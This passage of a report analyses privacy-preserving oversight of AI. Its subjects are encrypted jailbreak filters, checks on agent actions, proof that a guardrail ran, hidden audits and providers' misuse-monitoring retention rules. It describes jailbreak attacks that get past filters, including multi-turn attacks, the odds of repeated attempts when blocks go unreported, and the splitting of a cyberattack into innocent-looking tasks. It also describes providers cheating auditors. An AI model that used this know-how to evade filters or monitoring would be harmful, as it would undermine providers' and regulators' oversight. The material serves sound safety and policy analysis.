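| GradSafe | 607 | 3 | 294 |

Most of the protection came from the model itself, which gave no harmful answer to 87 percent of the attempts when it had no filter. Llama Guard blocked half of all attempts and prevented about a quarter of the harmful answers. GradSafe blocked more than a quarter of all attempts, but only three of those would have succeeded without it. JBShield blocked only attempts that would have failed anyway. The results therefore depend heavily on the model. A provider serving a model with little safety training would need a filter that catches what the model does not, which GradSafe and JBShield hardly did.

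Attacks spread over a conversation were the hardest to stop. The three filters let through 98.5 to 99.8 percent of the ActorAttack conversations, and Llama Guard prevented one harmful answer out of 98. The harmful purpose emerges gradually in such a conversation, so no single message has to look suspicious. Wang and colleagues tested three filters that read the whole exchange as readable text, and more than 10 percent of ActorAttack conversations still succeeded.

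JBShield's result differs from the detection accuracies of 77 to 100 percent that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same model. Because the encrypted filter agreed with the plaintext version, encryption cannot explain the gap, which probably comes from the set-up. Zhang and colleagues chose the most informative layers of the model, set the thresholds from sample data, and calibrated the filter with 30 examples of each attack before testing it on more of the same kind. Min and colleagues always used the model's last layer and one fixed pair of thresholds.

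This dependence on examples is awkward for a provider that uses HE. An ordinary provider can find new jailbreaks in its own traffic and use them to recalibrate its filter. An HE provider has to get examples from public collections, its own testers or other companies, and cannot check whether they resemble what its clients send.

### What stronger attacks and better filters would change

The experiment probably understates what a determined client could achieve. Min and colleagues took most of their design from Wang and colleagues but left out three of the nine attacks that Wang and colleagues tested. All three were adaptive, meaning they adjust their prompts to the target system. Two of them had the highest success rates against the undefended model, 49 and 91 percent. Averaged over all nine attacks, the undefended model gave harmful answers 23.7 percent of the time.

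Better filters exist, and the close agreement between encrypted and plaintext verdicts suggests that some would work about as well under HE. GuardReasoner was the strongest in the plaintext comparison, reducing the average attack success rate from 23.7 to 13.5 percent, but it writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and generating text is slow under HE. WildGuard, which gives its verdict without long reasoning, came close at 14.3 percent but refused comparatively many harmless prompts. The strongest attack, X-Teaming, which also unfolds over a conversation, succeeded at least 92 percent of the time against both filters.

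Min and colleagues also excluded filters that check the finished answer, because these can start only when the answer is complete and would lengthen an already slow process. The plaintext results suggest that this exclusion let few additional attacks through. With an older version of Llama Guard, 22.7 percent of attacks succeeded when it checked prompts and 22.5 percent when it checked answers.

### What the filters cost

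In Min and colleagues' tests, none of the filters added waiting time. They ran the model on one NVIDIA H200 GPU and the filter on another, and the filter always finished before the model had generated its 200 tokens, partly because encrypted generation is slow. A service that displayed each token as it arrived would have to hold back the first one until the filter finished.

The filters instead use extra memory or capacity. Run separately, Llama Guard needed about 140 gibibytes of extra GPU memory, GradSafe about 110 and JBShield only about 5. Llama Guard can avoid the extra memory by sharing ciphertexts with the main model, but it then takes up half of the space for requests. With prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, one set of ciphertexts holds 16 requests without the filter and eight with it, so a provider that fills every batch would serve half as many customers at a time.

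Blocking a prompt also saves no computation. An ordinary server can stop as soon as a filter rejects a prompt, but an HE server can't decrypt the filter's result, so even for a rejected prompt it computes the full answer and then multiplies it by a number close to zero.

Llama Guard also refused 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8 percent. JBShield refused one and GradSafe three, but this reflects how little they blocked overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful, Llama Guard would refuse about 18 harmless prompts, which is more than the number of harmful prompts it could catch. The provider wouldn't know about these mistaken refusals unless users complained, and to investigate a complaint it would need the user to disclose the prompt.

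### Blocking a request without learning of it

When an ordinary filter blocks a request, the client doesn't get the answer and the provider learns that someone asked. HE-Guardrail withholds the answer, but because g is encrypted under the client's key, the provider never learns that the filter blocked anything. It therefore cannot count the blocked requests, suspend an account, warn a likely victim or pass a case to investigators. It also cannot tell whether the filter is catching nothing because nobody is misusing the service or because the filter doesn't work.

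The client, by contrast, sees every refusal and can learn from it. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of producing a harmful answer and a 97 percent chance of being blocked, as with Llama Guard and the GCG prompts, and suppose that attempts are independent of one another. If a provider can see the blocks and suspends an account after the third, a client has about a 6 percent chance of success before losing the account. If the provider sees nothing and the client makes 50 attempts, the chance is

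1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real attempts are not independent, and a client who learns from refusals may do better than this. A suspended client can also open another account. Even so, a filter that stops 98 percent of attempts protects much less when clients risk nothing by trying, so limits on the number of requests matter more when the filter cannot report anything.

Human review is also impossible for the same reason. Min and colleagues point out that operators of ordinary services can read conversation histories when automatic filters fail, which is most likely with attacks that unfold over several turns. Providers that can read prompts also combine signals from many requests to combat misuse, but this is impossible if the signals are ciphertexts.

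A provider could learn the verdict if someone other than the client could decrypt g. The client's software and an independent organisation could split the key, as the two hospitals did, and use it only to decrypt that number. This would let the provider suspend users and compile statistics again, but it would also create a way for information to leave every private conversation. The organisation would have to make sure that the number was the filter's verdict and not a piece of the prompt. It would also have to know what the filter looks for, since a mechanism that reports fraud could also report pregnancy or trade union membership.

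### Checks on AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, calendars and files, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads an answer. Some companies may want an outside specialist to check each action beforehand, but the specialist would then see the company's private information. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents SealCall, which runs this check under homomorphic encryption (HE).

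In one example, an office agent may read internal price lists but may send only the public version of a quotation to one named customer. Before the agent sends an email, a program that the user controls, called the controller, collects the instructions, the proposed email and the relevant history. It condenses them into a list of up to 256 numbers, encrypts the list and sends it to the specialist. The specialist's server compares the list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns an encrypted similarity score for each. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the email if any score reaches a threshold.

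In a simplified example, two numbers represent each action. The proposed action is (0.6, 0.8), and the unsafe examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The server multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives similarities of 0.6 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the controller blocks the action because its similarity to the second example is above the threshold. The controller also checks that the action has not changed since the comparison, so that an agent cannot get approval for one email and send another.

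Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 recorded actions, of which 535 were unsafe. It had an F1 score of 0.840, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged actions that were unsafe with the share of unsafe actions that were flagged. SealCall also wrongly flagged 11.2 percent of the safe actions, which would be a nuisance for an agent that takes dozens of steps in a task. As in HE-Guardrail, encryption did not reduce accuracy. All 760 encrypted decisions that the researchers checked, across several scoring methods, matched the plaintext ones.

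The encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds, against about 19 millionths of a second for the same calculation on readable numbers. Adding the controller's preparation brought the total to 0.663 seconds, not counting network delays. This method requires far less computation than HE-Guardrail because the language processing happens on readable text on the user's side, and only a short comparison runs under encryption.

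Other results cast doubt on how well SealCall interprets its inputs. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted features, scored higher with the same inputs, at 0.913, and ran about four times as fast under encryption. With thresholds set to target 10 percent false alarms, a classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846, while SealCall, given the full context, scored 0.812. On this test, the fact that an agent was about to send something was apparently more useful than SealCall's analysis of what it was sending and to whom.

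Luo and colleagues tested for this weakness with 80 constructed scenarios, each containing a safe and an unsafe case in two wordings. All four versions proposed the same action, and the safe and unsafe cases differed only in the authorisation, such as which recipient it permitted. SealCall did not judge all four versions correctly in any scenario, whereas random guessing would do so in about five. The system therefore seems to have largely ignored the authorisation and given safe and unsafe versions the same verdict. The scenarios follow fixed templates and are less varied than real instructions, but they test what the quotation example requires.

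SealCall also does little for wider oversight. The user's controller holds the key and sees the verdict, while the specialist learns neither what the agent tried to do nor whether the controller stopped it. This suits a company that wants protection from its own agent's errors or from outsiders who manipulate the agent, but a company that intends harm can ignore the verdict. The user has to trust the specialist to run the agreed comparison, because the design assumes a semi-honest server.

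With zero-knowledge proofs, an auditor does learn the verdict, but without reading the message. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a system that attaches such proofs to messages sent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The auditor can verify that a message follows an expected rule, and a missing or invalid proof is itself a warning. The system adds negligible delay. The approach works best for rules that are easy to state as a calculation, such as whether a bill matches the recorded usage. It is harder to prove whether an email is fraudulent. A client could in principle prove that its prompt had passed Llama Guard, but as noted earlier, proofs for models with billions of parameters are still slow.

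Sealed hardware offers a faster way to show that a filter ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent and an open-source filter inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. With each response, the hardware can sign a statement identifying the filter's code and the exact input and output, while the agent's instructions stay secret. The system is meant to catch a developer who advertises a filter but leaves it out, whereas HE-Guardrail addresses a dishonest client.

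Jin and colleagues simulated 210 attempts at cheating by altering the filter's code, the signed statement or the response, and verification detected every one. Running the filter and the agent inside the TEE took 25 to 38 percent longer, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one. The developer can read the prompts and responses in this design, whereas a provider using HE-Guardrail cannot.

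HE-Guardrail provides no such statement. To check whether a provider was running the encrypted filter, a regulator would have to pose as a client, submit prompts that the filter should block and look at the replies.

Jin and colleagues stress that proving a filter ran does not show how good the filter is. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of the examples it flagged were harmless. Because users must be able to check the filter's code, a dishonest developer can also study it and design an agent whose misleading answers pass the filter and carry a valid signature.

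## Tests of audits in which the model stays hidden

Safety filters check one request at a time. An auditor who wants to judge a whole service usually sends it test queries and studies the answers. Suppose the regulator in the loan example submits 1,000 randomly chosen test applications and finds no violation, such as an applicant turned down because of nationality. If a fraction p of all applications led to a violation, the chance of finding none would be

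(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance that the test finds no violations falls to 5 percent when the violation rate p is about 0.003, so a regulator that finds none can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. In a year with a million applications, there could still be about 3,000 violations. The test would fail about 90 percent of the time to detect a fault that affects one application in 10,000.

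Even this modest result holds only if the model that answered the test queries also scores real applicants, and if the company cannot recognise those queries. Homomorphic encryption (HE) keeps the company from recognising them by their content, but it could still identify them if they came from an account in the regulator's name. HE also does not show which model ran, so the company could switch to a lenient model for everyone during the audit.

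### Providers that recognise the auditor

Companies have adapted to their auditors before. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching the company's advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up, which was cheaper than checking all advertisers. Audits of AI models are open to the same tactic. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that current practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance.

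Very little cheating may be enough. A common measure of unfairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. If the true gap is d and the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, Godinot and colleagues show that the provider must change at least

(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers to pass, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the test. With 200 applicants in each group, hiding one percentage point of excess unfairness takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers out of 400.

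Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, proposed choosing the queries so that every model of the known type that gives the same answers has nearly the same overall gap. They call such an audit manipulation-proof. If the company changes its model after the audit, the estimate remains valid, but only if the new model gives the same answers to the audit queries.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues instead gave the auditor a dataset with known correct answers. A provider that falsifies answers to look fair tends to get more of them wrong, and the auditor flags the provider if the errors exceed a threshold. The dataset has to be secret because, as the researchers proved, a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

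Even with a secret dataset, the simulated providers could conceal fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers trained models to predict employment from US census data and to classify photographs of celebrities, then faked the answers using four standard methods for making models fairer. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 reduced the concealable gap to zero in only one of four settings, smile recognition.

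More queries help so little because models make mistakes even when the provider is honest, and the auditor has to allow for them. If the threshold is 200 errors in 1,000 answers and the model makes 150 on its own, the provider can falsify 50 answers without crossing it. Smiles are easy to recognise, so the auditor could set a strict threshold for that task. Credit risk is probably more like the other three settings.

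### Hiding the questions from the provider

Godinot and colleagues, in August 2026, used cryptography to keep the provider from learning which answers the auditor looks at. Their protocol, R²esPIR, has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of cases, the candidate set.
2. The provider runs its model on every case and sends the auditor a digest, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing the answers later.
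3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset and fetches only those answers, using *private information retrieval*, a way to read one entry of a database without revealing which.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares a few of the answers with answers it already knows.

The retrieval relies on HE, with the auditor as the key holder. Suppose the provider's answers to four cases are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. It encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The provider multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

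(1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1

The sum is a ciphertext, which the auditor decrypts to get the third answer. The provider would have done exactly the same work for any other entry. Encryption here hides the auditor's choice from the provider, which makes oversight easier.

The known answers in the last step are called canaries. An auditor might collect them by using the public service as an ordinary customer before the audit. If the provider falsifies m of n answers, k canaries expose it with probability

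1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary, which the researchers set at 0.8. They applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card defaults, hate speech on Twitter, and COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending. In each case the provider wanted to hide half of its unfairness. The detection rates are for 50 canaries.

| Data and protected attribute | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden audit | Detected, ordinary | Detected, hidden |
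|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection remains very unlikely in the hate speech case because the model's gap was under one percentage point and the smaller language group made up only 8 percent of the cases.

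The improvement in the other rows depends on how cautious the provider is. To pass with probability 1 − δ, according to the main theorem, it is enough for the provider to change

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where d is now the gap in the candidate set and N_min the size of the smaller group there. The square root is a safety margin for the luck of the draw. In the COMPAS example the gap is 16.4 percentage points, the tolerance 8.2 and the margin, for an 80 percent chance of passing, 11.3. The margin is larger than the tolerance, so the provider removes the entire gap, which takes 156 changes.

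However, the number of changes given by the theorem is sufficient but may not be necessary. A rough calculation from ordinary sampling error suggests that about 94 changes would give the provider an 80 percent chance of passing. Fifty canaries would then expose it about 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in an ordinary audit. With 78 changes, it would be no easier to detect than in an ordinary audit, but it would fail about half of its audits. Hiding the questions therefore makes cheating riskier, though probably by less than the table suggests.

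The protocol takes little computation. Fetching an answer takes about a millisecond from a database of 128 kibibytes, enough for a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. The provider's main extra work is running its model on the longer list.

All the tests used models that answer yes or no. Canaries would be weaker evidence against a chatbot, whose answers can vary from one run to the next. The provider also knows the candidate set, so if the set is unrepresentative, the provider can behave well on those cases and badly elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues point out that private inference could remove the need for a candidate set, because the auditor could send its own encrypted questions to a committed model. They consider this too demanding for now.

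### Proving a property of secret weights

Canaries can only suggest that a provider answered from another model. A commitment ties the answers to particular weights. Take the scoring formula 2a + 3b again, with arithmetic modulo 101. The company keeps 2 and 3 secret but publishes 7² and 7³, which are 49 and 40. The auditor then chooses an applicant with a = 4 and b = 5, and the company reports a score of 23. The auditor can check the score using only the published numbers:

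49⁴ × 40⁵ = 27 and 7²³ = 27, modulo 101

The two sides agree because multiplying powers of 7 adds their exponents. If the company had saved effort by computing 2a + 2b, it would have reported 18, and 7¹⁸ is 45. With numbers this small, anyone could find the weights by trying exponents. Real systems use numbers far too large for that and mix in secret random values.

A language model needs more machinery, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain in outline. An audit could run as follows:

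1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The auditor chooses the test cases.
3. The provider runs the model on them and commits to every intermediate value.
4. The provider proves that each value follows from earlier ones. For matrix products it uses the *sumcheck* protocol, which reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the provider has to answer a random challenge, and a false sum almost certainly leads to a wrong answer. For functions such as softmax, it proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table.
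5. The provider reveals only the agreed property, such as the gap between two groups, and the auditor checks the proof.

The individual scores stay hidden as well, so the auditor cannot use them to work out the weights. The order of the first two steps also matters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *zkLLMPoT* that if a provider saw the test cases first, it could train its model to do well on those specific cases.

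In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues carried out such audits on small models. Their system, ZkAudit, also covers training. The provider commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on the data produced those weights, and later answers audit questions with further proofs. It cost $0.42 to check whether a film recommender ranked an item suspiciously low with an estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 with one accurate to within 1 point. Testing 1,020 training images for copyrighted material cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, measured how recommendations would have changed under different training and required proving the training twice.

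ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect tampering that happened before the provider committed to the data. South's MIT doctoral thesis, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), applies the same type of proof to claims about a model's performance and fairness. South distinguishes auditability, which lets people trace how a system behaved and who is responsible for harm, from verifiability, which lets them confirm a particular claim. Zero-knowledge proofs mainly provide verifiability.

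The models in these tests have grown much larger since 2024. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles a model of 400 billion parameters and also hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves every token of a reply for models of about 32 billion parameters.

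| System | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per 512-token test, main operations only | Yes | The model's score on the auditor's tests |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | about 9 seconds per 1,024-token text, in batches of 24 | Yes | One token per text, by default |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096-token text | No | The whole reply |

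At the rate in the first row, 1,000 test cases would take about a day and a half on one GPU, which is practical for an annual inspection. Sable's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, but it suits only models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

Some methods need less computation but disclose more of the model. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the client checks one random path through the network and sees the weights along it. Committing to a run of a model with 7 billion parameters took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds.

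Whole-number arithmetic also changes the model slightly. Sable's version of one model had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. An auditor who certifies the whole-number version has not certified the original, so the provider would have to serve the version used in the proof.

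The auditor still needs to know that customers receive answers from the committed model. Proving every answer would take a lot of computation, but the regulator could choose 1,000 of last year's loan scores at random and demand a proof for each. If all the proofs were valid, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that the company had used a different model for less than about 0.3 percent of applicants. The company could not cheat by recognising the tests, because it gave the scores before the regulator chose them. However, the regulator would need the original applications, which only the bank could supply under HE.

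*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand and sampling for services with a constant stream of requests. It recommends sealed hardware where the parties are willing to trust the manufacturer.

### Trials with real organisations

Most results so far come from simulations and laboratory measurements. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for research on private data, has tried audits that keep the model hidden with companies and a government body. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of these trials.

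In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study its recommendation algorithm. The company uploaded data about its videos and how strongly the algorithm recommended them to a secure server, and gave the researchers invented data to develop their code with. The researchers proposed a question, and Dailymotion reviewed their code and ran it on the real data. The researchers received only the result. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

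This was a real audit of a working system, and it avoided the extensive legal review that usually precedes access to company data. But the researchers had to trust that the uploaded records were complete. Beers and Toner mention protection against deleted logs and swapped models only as a possible future feature.

The other trial involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. It used a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an NVIDIA H100 GPU to hide the model from the institute and the test questions from Anthropic. Hiding the questions could be useful when they concern biological weapons, since they may themselves be dangerous to share. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, a researcher wrote the evaluation using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed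 the code, the TEE received the real files over an encrypted channel, and the researcher got the results.

The "real" files were also stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the test data were five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial tested the procedure without putting either organisation's secrets at risk. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the evaluation and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, which would presumably take much longer if the model were secret and more lawyers were involved.

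Beers and Toner write that scaling up to the largest models needs significant engineering but that the basic research problems are solved. Trask and colleagues, however, list problems that are still open. They say research is needed on how the timing of messages among many GPUs might leak information about the model. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, and the external researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company might want to keep secret.

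*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) extends the idea to individual decisions. A public agency wants a language model to help score research proposals, but applicants who knew the scoring rules could tailor their proposals to the model. In the proposed design, the model runs in a TEE and produces an *attested evaluation bundle* for each proposal, a signed and dated record of the output with fingerprints of the submitted file, the cleaned text the model read, the model and the scoring rules. If an applicant appeals, an independent board can compare the fingerprints with the versions the agency approved in advance.

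This would expose an agency that used a different model, dropped pages from a proposal or edited a score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that it would not show that the scoring rules were sensible or the model unbiased. A valid bundle also would not reveal that the agency had run the model five times and kept the score it liked, unless the sealed code counted its runs. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved versions itself, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it.

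So far this is only a design, with no deployment or measurements. Bicakci chose sealed hardware partly because zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters seemed to need an impractical amount of computation in April 2026. FlashProve and Sable have since weakened that argument. An agency could now consider proofs, at least for disputed decisions, but it would need a system that hides the model and covers the whole evaluation. Neither FlashProve nor Sable does both by default.

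### Problems that nobody thought to test for

All of these methods require the auditor to decide in advance what to test. A regulator who reads a thousand loan files might notice that the model penalises people who apply at night, or that a field labelled "branch" reveals where applicants were born. In a hidden audit, the regulator would have to suspect the problem first and express it as a calculation. This is easy for a gap in approval rates but much harder for something like manipulative advice.

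The restriction still lets auditors ask follow-up questions. With ZkAudit, they can propose a new calculation after the provider has committed to its model, and can base each question on earlier answers. zkLLMPoT is stricter, because the auditor fixes what to measure before the commitment and can choose only the test cases afterwards. With either system, every question costs money and reveals something about the model, and the provider has to cooperate. Beers and Toner acknowledge that in OpenMined's trials the owners could refuse any question.

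Beers and Toner argue for these tools because the usual alternative is no access at all. Companies turn researchers away by citing privacy, security and trade secrets, and an audit that keeps the model hidden leaves them with fewer excuses. The Dailymotion trial supports this argument, because the company opened data that the researchers could not otherwise have studied. The trial with Anthropic supports it less, because the model was public anyway. The tools don't give a company any reason to agree if it simply prefers not to be audited, so Beers and Toner also want legislation.

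Whether a hidden audit is an improvement therefore depends on what it replaces. A researcher with no access gains from an audit that answers even a narrow question. A regulator who can already demand readable records would be worse off accepting proofs instead, and would do better to use the proofs to check that the records are genuine.

None of these audits would detect a fraudster who asks a chatbot to write letters to pensioners, because the audits examine the model and not how clients use it.

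## How AI companies monitor customers whose data they agree not to keep

To catch that fraudster, a provider has to look at how clients use its model, which it usually does by keeping their prompts and answers for a while. OpenAI keeps the traffic of businesses that build on its models for up to 30 days by default, in what its documentation calls abuse monitoring logs. Some of these businesses obtain an exception called *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider commits not to keep prompts and answers after it has processed a request.

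Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider agrees not to store a customer's data. ZDR doesn't require homomorphic encryption (HE) or a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the prompt is normally readable in the provider's memory while the model processes it. A filter can check the prompt, block it and report that it did so. But the provider keeps no record of the prompt, so if the police ask a week later about a wave of scam letters, its staff have nothing to search. Its software also can't compare new prompts with earlier ones. ZDR therefore shows how much oversight depends on records, apart from the effects of encryption.

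OpenAI still keeps some data from customers who have ZDR. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them. The machines that run the model can hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for its staff to examine, because US law requires it to report such material. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

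### Why Anthropic began to keep prompts

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable Claude models, which it calls Mythos-class. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, which was on general sale. The rule applied wherever customers used these models, including through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumers were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up for these models or stay with older ones.

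Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains the rule by citing attacks that can be detected only by examining many requests together. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. The others are larger campaigns, such as state espionage and extortion with stolen data.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is dangerous because small chances of success add up over many attempts, as they did with the encrypted filters. But it is the weaker argument for keeping prompts, because a provider with zero data retention can suspend an account after several blocks without keeping the text. Unlike a provider that uses homomorphic encryption, it sees each block as it happens. Stored prompts become more useful if the attacker spreads 300 variations evenly over 100 accounts. No account then has more than three blocked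 prompts, but software that compares the texts could detect that they are nearly identical.

Counting blocked prompts doesn't work when every request looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary, but together they may be preparation for a cyberattack.

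Suppose a service has a million accounts, and in one month 10,000 of them ask about software weaknesses, 10,000 about remote access and 10,000 about detection tools. An alert triggered by any of these subjects could flag up to 30,000 accounts. If only 500 accounts ask about all three, an alert on the combination would produce a list short enough for people to review. Most of the 500 would probably be security staff doing their jobs, and the provider would need more than account numbers to tell them apart from the attackers.

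In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, after splitting the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations, which would have been much harder without records.

One campaign cannot show how common such attacks are, and the 2026 announcements add little. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it involved business customers' stolen login details, but the announcement gives no number of cases. OpenAI's example is hypothetical. The most useful figure would be the share of attacks found in the 30-day logs that had already passed the checks on single requests.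 Without it, the argument for retention rests on a plausible mechanism and a few examples.

A thirty-day window is also a compromise, because software that compares requests within it cannot connect two steps of an attack six weeks apart unless it flagged the first one. Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

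### What customers objected to

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled procedure, for instance after an automated system flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access.

Many customers still found the rule unacceptable. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data violated privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This overstates the law, since the GDPR lets suppliers store personal data under certain conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* (2026) more cautiously calls such retention "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR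 and the rules for health and financial records.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, had a practical objection rather than a regulatory one. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose the questions. Even if reviewers handle stored data properly, a thief or a court can still get at it. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, a court in *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers, whose data it had never kept.

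In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but said the rule was essential to detect attacks spanning several requests. Anthropic probably believed in the safety measure, since it accepted a commercial loss for it, but it was not willing to accept that loss for long.

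### Scanning records that the customer keeps

OpenAI responded first. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but proposed to find them without giving its staff access to what customers write. Under PSP, data moves as follows:

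1. The customer sends a prompt. OpenAI's existing filters check it on its own, and the model answers.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the customer controls. In a second version, they go into OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together. OpenAI's policy newsletter adds that they discard the data after the analysis.
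4. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act, for example by restricting access. The customer can investigate with its own records and may share some of them to appeal.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers. With EFS, a customer can keep prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. It sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

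| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and answers stay | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | With the customer, or in OpenAI's storage |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| Who operates the detection | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
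| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | No content, if the customer chooses fully automated review | Category and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |

The three parts of EFS (storage, keys and fully automated review) are separate options. A bank, for example, could keep the data in its own account and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for any of the three parts, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage and for reading and transferring the data.

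### Software that has to read what it scans

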